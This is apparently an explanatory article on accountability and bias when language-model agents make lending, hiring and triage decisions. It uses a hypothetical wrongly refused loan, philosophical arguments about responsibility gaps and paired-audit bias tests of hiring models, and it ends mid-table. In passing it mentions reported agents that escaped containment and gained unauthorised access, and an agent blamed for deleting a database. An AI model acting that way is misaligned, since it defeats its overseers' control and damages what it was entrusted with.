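# Accountability and bias when language-model agents act in high-stakes settings

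## How a language-model agent reaches a decision, and who stands behind it

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, chooses and carries out the steps of a task. Banks have begun to use these agents to prepare loan decisions. Employers use them to screen job applicants, hospitals to sort patients by urgency, and public offices to handle records. An agent may treat some groups of people worse than others. When it makes a harmful mistake, it can also be hard to tell who is accountable, because the model, the software around it and the data it draws on often come from different organisations.

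### How an agent works

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is ordinary software that converts the model's output into actions and passes the results back. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common loop in which the model writes a plan, the scaffolding carries out an action, and the model receives the result as an observation before the cycle repeats. The paper adds that words like "plan" are a convenience. The model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it, but this doesn't show whether the model thinks as a person does.

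A loan agent's loop might start with standing instructions, in plain English, to check the applicant's income, fetch a credit history, compare debts with the bank's limits and write a recommendation. The scaffolding combines these instructions with the application form and a list of tools the model may call, then sends everything to the model. The model returns a request that names the credit-history tool and the applicant. The scaffolding runs the request, adds the reply to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model returns a recommendation instead of another request. The agent's memory consists of what the scaffolding keeps and shows the model again, which is the text so far and sometimes notes from earlier cases. An investigator can later reconstruct the run from the execution trace, a log of every input, output and tool call, if someone kept it.

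Conventional banking software also works through steps, but in an order that a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model picks the next step, so it can handle a blurry photo of a pay slip or an unusual source of income that nobody wrote a rule for. This makes the agent less predictable. The model's output involves random sampling, so the same file can get a different answer on a second run, and a small change in wording can also change the result. Most agents inside companies combine fixed rules with some freedom for the model, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

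The mortgage agent that the Canadian bank TD began using in January 2026 is a mixture of this sort. It classifies an applicant's documents, extracts figures, calculates income, checks the numbers against some of the bank's policies, looks for discrepancies and writes a memo for a human underwriter. TD (2026) puts the average time at under three minutes, down from 15 hours. Because language models are unreliable at arithmetic, the developers have the model call a calculator or a spreadsheet, as American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* explains. The bank declined to say which model the agent uses.

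### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a loan agent from a software company, the application developer. That company built the agent on a language model from another firm, the model developer, and connected it to an outside credit database, whose owner is the tool provider. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. One of the bank's loan officers confirms or overturns each recommendation.

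An applicant, Ms Marsh, earns $4,000 a month. With the new loan, her debt payments would be $1,400 a month, or 35% of her income. The bank refuses anyone above 40%, so she should get the loan. In March she paid off a car loan that had cost her $350 a month, but the credit database has no closing date for it, so her credit file still lists the payment. The bank statements she uploaded show that the payments stopped. The application developer had instructed the agent to rely on the credit file whenever documents disagree; without that instruction, the agent would have flagged the conflict. The agent therefore counts $1,750 in monthly payments, nearly 44% of her income, and writes a one-page memo recommending refusal. The memo gives the 44% figure but leaves out the conflicting bank statements. The officer reads it and confirms the refusal, and Ms Marsh receives a letter about excessive debt.

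| Party | Decided | Could see | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train the model and on what terms to sell it | Its own test results; nothing of the bank's lending policy | The model, for all customers at once |
| Application developer | The instruction to prefer the credit file; what goes into the memo | The agent's design, and its logs if the contract allows | Instructions, tools, layout of the memo |
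| Tool provider | How to collect and correct records | The car-loan record, but not the use the bank made of it | The missing closing date |
| Bank | The 40% limit, the purchase, the time officers get per file | Its policies, the application, the memo; little of the model | The limit, the review procedure, the supplier, this refusal |
| Loan officer | To confirm | The memo, and the documents on request | This refusal |
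| Ms Marsh | What to submit | The letter and her own papers | Nothing directly; she can complain or ask for a correction |

Ms Marsh knows she was refused the car loan, but she cannot see the calculation that went wrong. The tool provider can correct the record but has no way of knowing that a refusal depended on it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, find that in real deployments, too, no single party has a complete view of how the system behaves. They match each party with the records it can use to give its account, such as evaluation reports for the model developer, application logs for the application developer, audit trails for the deployer and sign-off records for the professional who reviews the output. An investigator of the Marsh refusal would need the software company's logs and the database's correction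 history to make much sense of the bank's audit trail.

In practice, the number of companies in the chain varies. TD's research centre built the bank's agent, so TD is both application developer and deployer. Abrigo (2026), a software company, announced lending agents for community banks. These agents run on Amazon's cloud, which adds a platform provider. FinTech Global's *nCino launches Mortgage MCP for AI agent integration* (2026) reports that nCino, another supplier of banking software, lets lenders connect an AI agent they already use to its mortgage system, where the agent can trigger income checks and run automated underwriting. nCino logs every action and lets lenders require a person's confirmation for high-impact ones, though its examples of high-impact actions (archiving a loan officer, restructuring a branch) concern staff, not borrowers.

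A lending system can also make mistakes when the applicant's file is correct. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that extracts lending rules from the bank's own policy documents before checking applications against them, so misreading a policy could lead to a wrong result. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test that uses synthetic bank statements and borrower profiles, baseline models showed weak accuracy at mortgage underwriting tasks.

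### Who answers, and in what sense

Much of this literature takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026) and *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) both quote his 2007 wording. The claim that somebody is accountable is therefore incomplete until one adds to whom, for what, and with what consequence.

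The refused loan involves several such relations at once. The officer answers to a manager for confirming the memo and risks a reprimand. The bank answers to a financial regulator for its lending procedures and risks a fine. The software company answers to the bank for the instruction about credit files and risks losing a customer. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* distinguishes the forum from the principal, the party that delegates the work. The bank is the software company's principal and may be content with an agent that is fast and mostly right, but the regulator, which delegated nothing, has other standards. Ms Marsh has little power as a forum. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) requires that a forum be able to request information from the actor, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Ms Marsh might be able to get information, but she needs a court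 or a regulator to impose a sanction.

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish accountability from both transparency and liability. If a bank published all its logs but nobody was in a position to judge them, it would be transparent but unaccountable. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and a bank could meet that duty by compensating Ms Marsh without explaining the refusal.

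Responsibility is the attribution of an outcome to somebody. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in dividing it into causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. For causation, the paper suggests a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The missing closing date passes this test, because the rest of the set would not have produced a refusal without it. The instruction to prefer the credit file, the 40% limit, the model's output and the officer's confirmation also pass. Because so many elements pass, finding that a party is causally responsible settles little.

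Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and it normally requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what one was doing. The officer had control but could not see the conflict from the memo. The application developer could have foreseen that credit records go out of date, so the case for blaming the developer looks stronger. Blame also depends on the officer's role responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties attached to the position. Porter and colleagues want such duties to be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An order to verify every figure is not achievable if the bank allows four minutes a file. Banks may not have considered this, since they often let AI score borrowers and draft memos without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*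 (2026).

Legal responsibility can land on a party that did nothing wrong itself. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the law can hold one party vicariously responsible with no causal contribution of its own, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The disagreement shrinks if one counts the employee's act as the employer's. In either case the bank may owe compensation even if every manager in it behaved well. (Which legal duties fall on developers and which on deployers varies by jurisdiction.)

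The agent can cause an outcome and can have a task, but Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot have moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Companies can have such duties. It is disputed whether this always leaves someone who can fairly be blamed, or whether there is sometimes a "responsibility gap". Having many contributors makes it even harder to assign responsibility, which is known as the problem of many hands.

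### Three measures of bias

The Marsh refusal might be bad luck, or it might be one of many such refusals if the lenders that forget to report closing dates happen to serve mostly one ethnic group. Bias means a difference between groups in how a system treats people or in the outcomes they get, and treatment and outcomes need different measurements.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the agent approves 60 from A and 45 from B. The gap in selection rates is 15 percentage points. The four-fifths ratio, which comes from US hiring guidelines, divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, which here gives 45/60 = 0.75. A ratio under 0.8 is a warning sign. The two measures can disagree. Approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by only 2 points but give a ratio of 0.6, while 90% and 75% differ by 15 points but pass with a ratio of 0.83. Both measures also miss harm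 among approved applicants, such as higher interest rates on loans to qualified people from one group.

Neither number shows whether the agent reacted to group membership as such. For that, auditors run a paired audit: they submit the same file twice and change only a sign of the group, usually the applicant's name. If they do this with 50 files and the decision differs in 4, the flip rate is 8%. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a test of agents in hiring, lending and medical triage, define it in a way that comes to

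$$F = \frac{\#\{\, i : D_i \neq D'_i \,\}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of files, *D* is the decision on file *i* under a name typical of one group, *D*′ is the decision on the same file under a name typical of the comparison group, and the top line counts the files on which the two differ. Here that is 4/50.

The flip rate ignores direction, so if two of the four flips favour each group, the groups have equal approval rates despite the 8% flip rate. The model's decision may also vary between runs on identical text. If it approves a file on 90% of runs, two runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Morla and colleagues therefore resubmit identical files to measure this noise. They also warn that names signal social class and familiarity as well as race, so a flip is a response to all of these signals together.

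Equal treatment and equal outcomes can conflict even when the agent makes no errors. An agent that applies the 40% debt limit exactly and ignores names has a flip rate of zero. But if 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 45 of the 100 in group B fall within the limit, the four-fifths ratio is again 0.75. The bank could equalise the approval rates by raising group B's limit to 44%, if 15 more of its applicants qualify at that level. Then an applicant with debts at 42% of income would get the loan in group B but not in group A, and relabelling group B's files as group A's would flip 15% of them. Someone who regards the 40% limit as a fair test of ability to repay will object to the separate limits, while someone who thinks the groups' debts differ because of past discrimination will object to the single limit. No measure can settle this disagreement. Other definitions of fairness also conflict.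 Morla and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is subject to the impossibility results, theorems showing that several attractive definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once except in special cases.

### When advice becomes action

Lending is a sensitive domain, meaning one where a decision affects someone's health, liberty, income, credit, housing or legal position. Mistakes there are serious and hard to undo. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but a buyer wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house because the seller will not wait for an appeal.

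How much damage a mistake can do depends on what the agent can access or change and how freely it can choose, which IMDA calls its action-space and its autonomy. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps while working alongside the agent, approves only critical steps, or observes and audits later. If the agent can only read files and write a memo, someone can still catch an error before it affects Ms Marsh, but if it can also send the letter and record the refusal, the error reaches her before anyone has checked.

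Errors can also grow when agents act on them. Reid and colleagues imagine a chain of agents in a factory, where the first misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K and a purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for ten times the material needed. Bias can also enter at intermediate steps. An agent might request extra documents more often from one group than from another but approve both at the same rate, so comparing approval rates would not reveal the bias. Morla and colleagues stress that a model can produce even-handed text and still make uneven decisions, so its answers to questions about race or gender do not settle how it will act.

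When a human must sign off on a decision, the agent is formally only an adviser. At TD, for example, a credit adjudicator decides. The signature's value as a safeguard depends on what the signer sees and checks, and Patrick Hall of George Washington University warned in American Banker that people can get bored and fail to check everything. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and according to IMDA, people review the work both after the agents have assessed the financial documents and at the end. In the Marsh case, a person checking at that earlier point would have seen the bank statements and the credit file together.

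## Arguments about whether anyone is responsible

Each party in the Marsh case contributed to a wrong refusal, and each can blame someone else. The officer relied on the memo, the software company relied on the credit file, and the database owner recorded what lenders reported. Excuses like these may only make the responsible person hard to find, in which case better records would help. Some philosophers think that everyone's excuse can be valid at once, so that an investigator with a perfect log would still find nobody to blame.

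### From many hands to learning machines

In the mid-1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, explains them through the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients with overdoses in the 1980s. One barrier is the problem of many hands. Teams write software together, so often no single person made the mistake. Developers also call errors "bugs", as if no one could have prevented them. People blame the computer and stop looking for a person who is responsible. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them in the licence terms.

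Nissenbaum thought that responsible people exist but that working habits and contracts let them avoid accountability, so she proposed ways to restore it. The barriers she described are easy to find in lending, where an officer can tell Ms Marsh that "the system" declined her. Software sold with the promise of removing human prejudice often relies on records of biased human decisions, as an essay on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023) points out.

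Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues for a stronger conclusion. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

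Matthias argues that when a learning machine causes harm, it can be unjust to blame anyone. He imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Society won't give up such machines, Matthias argues, so it faces a "responsibility gap". He doesn't expect human supervision to close it, because the machine is often too fast for a supervisor or has better information, and if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine.

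The Marsh refusal is a poor example of this gap, because the software company wrote the instruction to prefer the credit file and could have foreseen what would happen when a file was out of date. But suppose the company had instructed the agent to flag every conflict, and the agent did so in 997 of 1,000 test files, then failed on Ms Marsh's for no reason anyone could find. Nobody could have predicted that particular failure. Unlike the lift, a language model usually stays fixed between updates, but Matthias thinks designers lose some control over any neural network because they can't read what it has learned and can only test it.

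But the company did know that the agent would miss about three conflicts in every thousand. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that statistics about how well most lifts perform don't guarantee against an error and so can't settle who is responsible. This is the weakest step in his argument. A driver who knows that his brakes fail at one stop in 300 can't say which stop it will be, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Much of the later debate is about whether knowing the error rate makes someone responsible for the individual errors.

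### The robot, the pilot and the loan officer

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each killing. Killing people when no one can answer for it, he says, treats the enemy like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

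Sparrow then rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers may have disclosed the risk to the buyer, and in any case an autonomous machine can choose differently from what they intended, much as grown children do. Commanding officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to blame them once the weapon really picks its own targets. The usual view of the machine itself appears on a 1979 IBM slide, which the Blog of the APA discusses: "A computer can never be held accountable." Sparrow's reason is that responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Since nobody can be held responsible, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

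Not all of this applies to a bank. Lending has no principle equivalent to the rule about killing in war, though Ms Marsh also has a claim to know who refused her and why. Sparrow's argument is also weaker for less autonomous machines, and an agent that copies a figure from a credit file because it was instructed to is hardly choosing its own ends.

Sparrow's remarks on human approval fit the loan case better. He accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma until combat became too fast for people to take part. But a fighter pilot, he adds, may depend on a display where software has already labelled each aircraft friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for firing. The same difficulty arises for the loan officer with a one-page memo.

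In practice people often blame the pilot or the officer anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She argues that automation moves control away from the operator, but public ideas about who is in charge change more slowly than the machinery, so blame stays with the person at the controls.

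In a policy brief, George Mason University (2026) gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver was the last safeguard on paper but, according to the brief, could not intervene in practice, and the same pattern is now appearing with AI agents. The case is less tidy than that. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Someone in a crumple zone can be partly at fault. Elish's complaint is about proportion, and it would apply to a bank that disciplined the loan officer and left the four-minute time limit alone. (How many errors officers catch with more time is a question for experiments.)

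### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow both asked who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this problem the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a computer-aided diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain a decision to citizens, often because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts at private contractors. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

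The Marsh case shows that one of these gaps can exist without the others. It probably has no culpability gap, because the instruction about credit files was careless, but it does have a moral accountability gap, because the officer can't explain a conflict that the memo left out. If a public housing office used the same agent to assess tenants, there could also be a public accountability gap. If the bank's managers bought the agent for its speed without asking how it handles conflicting documents, they left a gap in active responsibility.

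Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the distinctions to criticise quick fixes. A technical explanation of the agent's output, produced months later, doesn't show that anybody could have foreseen the error. Blame doesn't always require an explanation, either. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon into battle can be culpable even if nobody can explain what it did. Compensation without fault would help Ms Marsh but give the managers little reason to look for the next error, especially at a company that can easily afford the payments.

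Some of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four responsibility gaps are more puzzling than others. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, it is hard to see whom to blame. But a manager who couldn't be bothered to ask about conflicting documents is guilty of ordinary negligence, and others can blame the manager for it. So when there is a gap in active responsibility, there is often no gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept something close to this when they write that managers who release a vehicle they know to be unpredictable should have known better.

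### Somebody chose to use it

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer Sparrow by comparing robots with child soldiers. A child may be too immature to bear full responsibility for a killing, but this doesn't excuse the adults who armed the child. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent and is responsible for the result. Simpson and Müller accept that a responsibility gap can exist when children commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen. That case differs from a military robot's because nobody gave the children the task, while somebody always deploys the robot.

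The bank also gave the loan agent its task, but it might have chosen carefully and bought an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its officers did. For cases like this, Simpson and Müller introduce a tolerance level, the reliability that a product must achieve given its costs, its benefits and who bears the risk. Someone is responsible if a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, but it may be nobody's fault if the bridge collapses in rain expected once in 300 years. Regulators have to judge a drug by its rate of side effects across all patients, since one bad reaction proves little. The company that sells the drug remains responsible for the harm, because it knew that some would occur, but it isn't blameworthy if the rate stays within the tolerance level.

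Suppose a regulator tolerates one wrongful refusal per 1,000 loan applications, and a bank handles 20,000, so the limit is 20. If an audit finds 60 wrongful refusals, someone at the bank or its supplier has probably done a bad job. If it finds 20, the bank still owes those 20 people an answer, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. The error rate therefore helps establish whether anyone is to blame, which Matthias thought it couldn't do.

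An average can hide large differences between groups, though. If 2,000 of the applicants belong to a minority and they receive 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals, their rate is 7.5 per 1,000, compared with about 0.28 for everyone else. Simpson and Müller would object to this disparity because they want risks to be fair to each person as well as low in total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that designers and users may be unable to know that a system discriminates. They also worry about who sets the limit, since engineers might honestly believe they had done everything reasonable when the public would disagree.

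Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new machines. These practices are certainly flexible, but Elish's cases suggest that they can lead people to blame the wrong person, and Matthias was asking who deserves blame, not whether people will find someone to blame.

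Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps exist and are welcome. When two patients need the last intensive-care bed, any choice is terrible, and leaving it to a machine might spare a doctor the burden. This argument does not help the bank, because Ms Marsh's file involved no tragic choice, only a car loan she had already paid off.

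### Responsibility without a guilty individual

It may be a mistake to look for a guilty individual. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about it and controls what is done in its name. Suppose three managers agree to adopt the loan agent only if it is accurate enough and officers have enough time to check it. One doubts the accuracy, another doubts the time, and the third is satisfied on both. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the bank adopts the agent, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. The bank plainly made this decision, though it would be odd to attribute it to any one manager.

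A company has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", in a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, but it can still explain itself, pay and change its procedures. Sparrow's requirement that a responsible party be able to suffer would exclude companies as well as robots, which is a reason to doubt the requirement outside criminal punishment. Group responsibility has a more serious limit. The bank, the software company and the model developer have contracts with each other but no shared procedure for making decisions, so group responsibility addresses the problem of many hands within each company but not along the chain between them.

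*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. A bank director could sign for every refusal that the agent recommends. This would give a refused applicant such as Ms Marsh someone to write to, and give the director a reason to ask awkward questions before signing. The director still wouldn't deserve blame for an error that nobody could foresee. If the signature merely shielded careless engineers, the director would be another crumple zone, taking the blame for their mistakes.

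In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener distinguishes answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. His example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would still be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener concludes that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fully met that obligation.

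Kiener reverses the problem of many hands by rejecting the idea that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. On Kiener's view, when several contributions together produce a harm, every contributor who had a duty to guard against it must answer for it, so AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. How strongly each must answer may depend on their causal contribution, and philosophers disagree about how to measure that. If causing is a transfer of energy, someone whose contribution was insufficient by itself has done less than someone whose act was enough alone. The first person can count as having done more under a theory that measures causal contribution by whether the harm would have happened without it.

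Kiener's view is attractive for Ms Marsh because it means the database owner can't dismiss her on the grounds that the bank made the final decision. The model developer is a harder case because, although it contributed to the refusal, whether it was obliged to guard against mistaken loan refusals depends on what one expects from the maker of a general-purpose model. One person who can reopen the file might also help Ms Marsh more than six separate apologies. Kiener acknowledges that an abundance of responsible parties is hard to deal with in practice.

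### Designing for control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to design systems so that a suitable person to hold responsible exists beforehand, instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards. They adopt an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. This account has two conditions. Tracking requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain to understand what the system can and can't do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be able to act accordingly.

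The Marsh system fails both tracking and tracing. It fails tracking because the bank's reason for the 40% limit is to avoid loans that people can't repay, yet the evidence that Ms Marsh could repay hers had no effect on the result. It fails tracing because the officer knew about the duty to review but not about the rule on credit files, while the engineer who wrote the rule had no part in the review. To fix this, the bank could have the memo show any conflict between documents and train the officers to deal with it. The agent wouldn't have to understand anything new, because tracking applies to the people and the software together.

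In this account, it is hard to decide whose reasons are "relevant". A bank wants cheap decisions and few defaults, applicants want accurate decisions, and a system can track one set of reasons and neglect the other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping the people involved and their reasons, which would reveal the conflict but not resolve it. Managers might also satisfy the tracing condition only nominally, by sending someone on a training course. The condition requires a real capacity to act, so an officer who knows the agent's weaknesses but has no time to check for them doesn't satisfy it.

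### What changes with language-model agents

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think much of the trouble with agents begins with the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Kant used the word for a rational being's capacity to act on moral principles it has given itself. Today's agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. When a company blames an agent's "autonomous behaviour" for a deleted database, it invites people to understand the word in Kant's sense and to stop asking who set the permissions, designed the training and approved the deployment.

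The distinction weakens any attempt to apply Sparrow's argument to present agents, since his case against blaming the officer depends on a machine that really chooses. But Medsker and Virmani go too far when they add that an agent's apparent decisions always reduce to objectives and constraints that people chose. That is true of permissions but less true of a trained model, because developers choose the data and the training method and still get behaviour nobody intended. Matthias's problem remains for that behaviour, whatever word one uses.

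Medsker and Virmani name three causes of an "accountability vacuum". No single party controls the whole chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing legal and ethical norms assume that humans make decisions one after another. Only the first clearly applies to Ms Marsh's case, since the agent waited for an officer and lending is already heavily regulated. Speed would matter more if the agent could send the refusal itself.

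Prompted by reports of agents that escaped containment and gained unauthorised access, Burgess (2026) allocates responsibility more definitely in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. He uses promise theory, which models systems whose parts act independently. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another. Burgess infers that the receiver of an output decides whether to use it, as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. He calls this the Downstream Principle.

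On this principle, the model provider is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The agent's builder is responsible for how the agent uses the response and its tools, including the decision to accept what the credit database returns. Burgess gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" and makes the end user finally responsible for having used the chain at all. By accepting the terms and conditions, the user takes on the risk of ordinary use and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. He allows that negligence could shift the balance of blame, and that the chain of responsibility in a system of many agents may have no single end.

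The end user in the Marsh case is the bank, acting through its officer. Ms Marsh never chose the agent or accepted its terms, and Burgess expects the agent to fix any problems that affect third parties like her. For the bank, the allocation of responsibility is partly reasonable, because it can ask for test results, try the agent on old files and switch to another supplier. The officer could also have rejected the memo, but nothing in it showed a reason to.

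Being able to refuse something doesn't make a person responsible for accepting it if they couldn't tell what was wrong with it. A diner can refuse a contaminated meal, but doesn't deserve blame for eating it if the contamination was invisible. Appealing to terms and conditions makes the case for holding users responsible weaker still. Burgess himself notes that people often agree to them with little thought, and Nissenbaum treated such terms as a barrier to accountability. It would be fairer to hold users responsible in proportion to what they can inspect and refuse. The bank would then answer for failing to test the agent on conflicting documents, and the software company for its rule about credit files, while a private person who clicked "accept" would answer for very little.

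### What the bank should do

These arguments lead to different instructions for the bank. The most familiar kind of ethical framework is a list of principles, such as the one the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, which includes fairness, transparency and accountability. Relational accountability starts from the people the bank must answer to, as in Bovens's definition and Kiener's account of the lorry driver. A professional-duty model is based on what a competent person in each role should do. Meaningful human control is a standard for the design of the whole system.

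| Framework | Before the bank uses the agent | When Ms Marsh complains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of principles | Adopt policies on fairness, transparency and accountability; test against them | Check whether the refusal followed the policies | Doesn't say which principle wins or who must act |
| Relational accountability | Decide who will answer to applicants and who can overrule the bank | Tell her which debts the agent counted, hear her evidence and reconsider | Starts with people who know enough to complain |
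| Professional duty | Set achievable duties for officers, engineers and managers, and give them time | Ask whether each person did the job competently | Can load the blame onto the officer |
| Meaningful human control | Show conflicts in the memo; make sure someone understands the agent's limits and can act | Find where the evidence stopped affecting the decision | Leaves open whose reasons count |

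The list of principles requires the least of the bank in this case. The bank could publish its 40% limit, apply it to everybody and name a department in charge of AI without discovering that Ms Marsh had paid off her car loan. Relational accountability would probably uncover the error, because she would recognise the old loan once someone showed her the calculation, but it wouldn't help an applicant who got the same letter and didn't complain.

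Professional duty and meaningful human control could prevent the refusal, but they cost money. An underwriter who sees a debt ratio of 44% against a limit of 40% has good reason to check the bank statements, but can do so only if the bank allows more than four minutes. If it doesn't, the underwriter should be able to decline to sign. Otherwise, the bank is imposing a duty that nobody could fulfil while keeping an employee it can blame.

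## Controlled tests of whether models and agents discriminate

To meet these duties, a bank needs to know whether its agent treats similar applicants differently. A paired audit can test this by submitting the same file under two names. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported an experiment that sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The experiment is much faster with a language model, since nobody has to wait for an employer to phone. Most of the large tests of language models so far concern hiring, with fewer on medicine and fewer still on lending.

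### Counting the split decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models in a paired audit. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each prompt showed only one candidate, so it did not reveal the comparison.

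In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, and those pairs carry no information about which names a model favours. The evidence is in the split pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, split 1,396 of them. In 953 only the candidate with the White-coded name got a yes, and in 443 only the candidate with the Black-coded name did. The gap in callback rates is therefore

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212,$$

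or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split would be if the model had no preference. Each split pair would then be like the toss of a fair coin, and about 698 would fall on each side. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(510-1)^2}{1{,}396} \approx 185.6.$$

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so it is a very unlikely explanation for 185.6. The test assumes the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true when four of them share an advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also redrew whole advertisements at random 2,000 times, recalculating the gap each time, and put it between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

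The same arithmetic works for the other models. In this selection, a negative gap favours Black-coded names:

| Model | Only White-coded name got a yes | Only Black-coded name got a yes | Split pairs | Gap (points) | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 185.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | 143.1 |
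| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | 104.3 |

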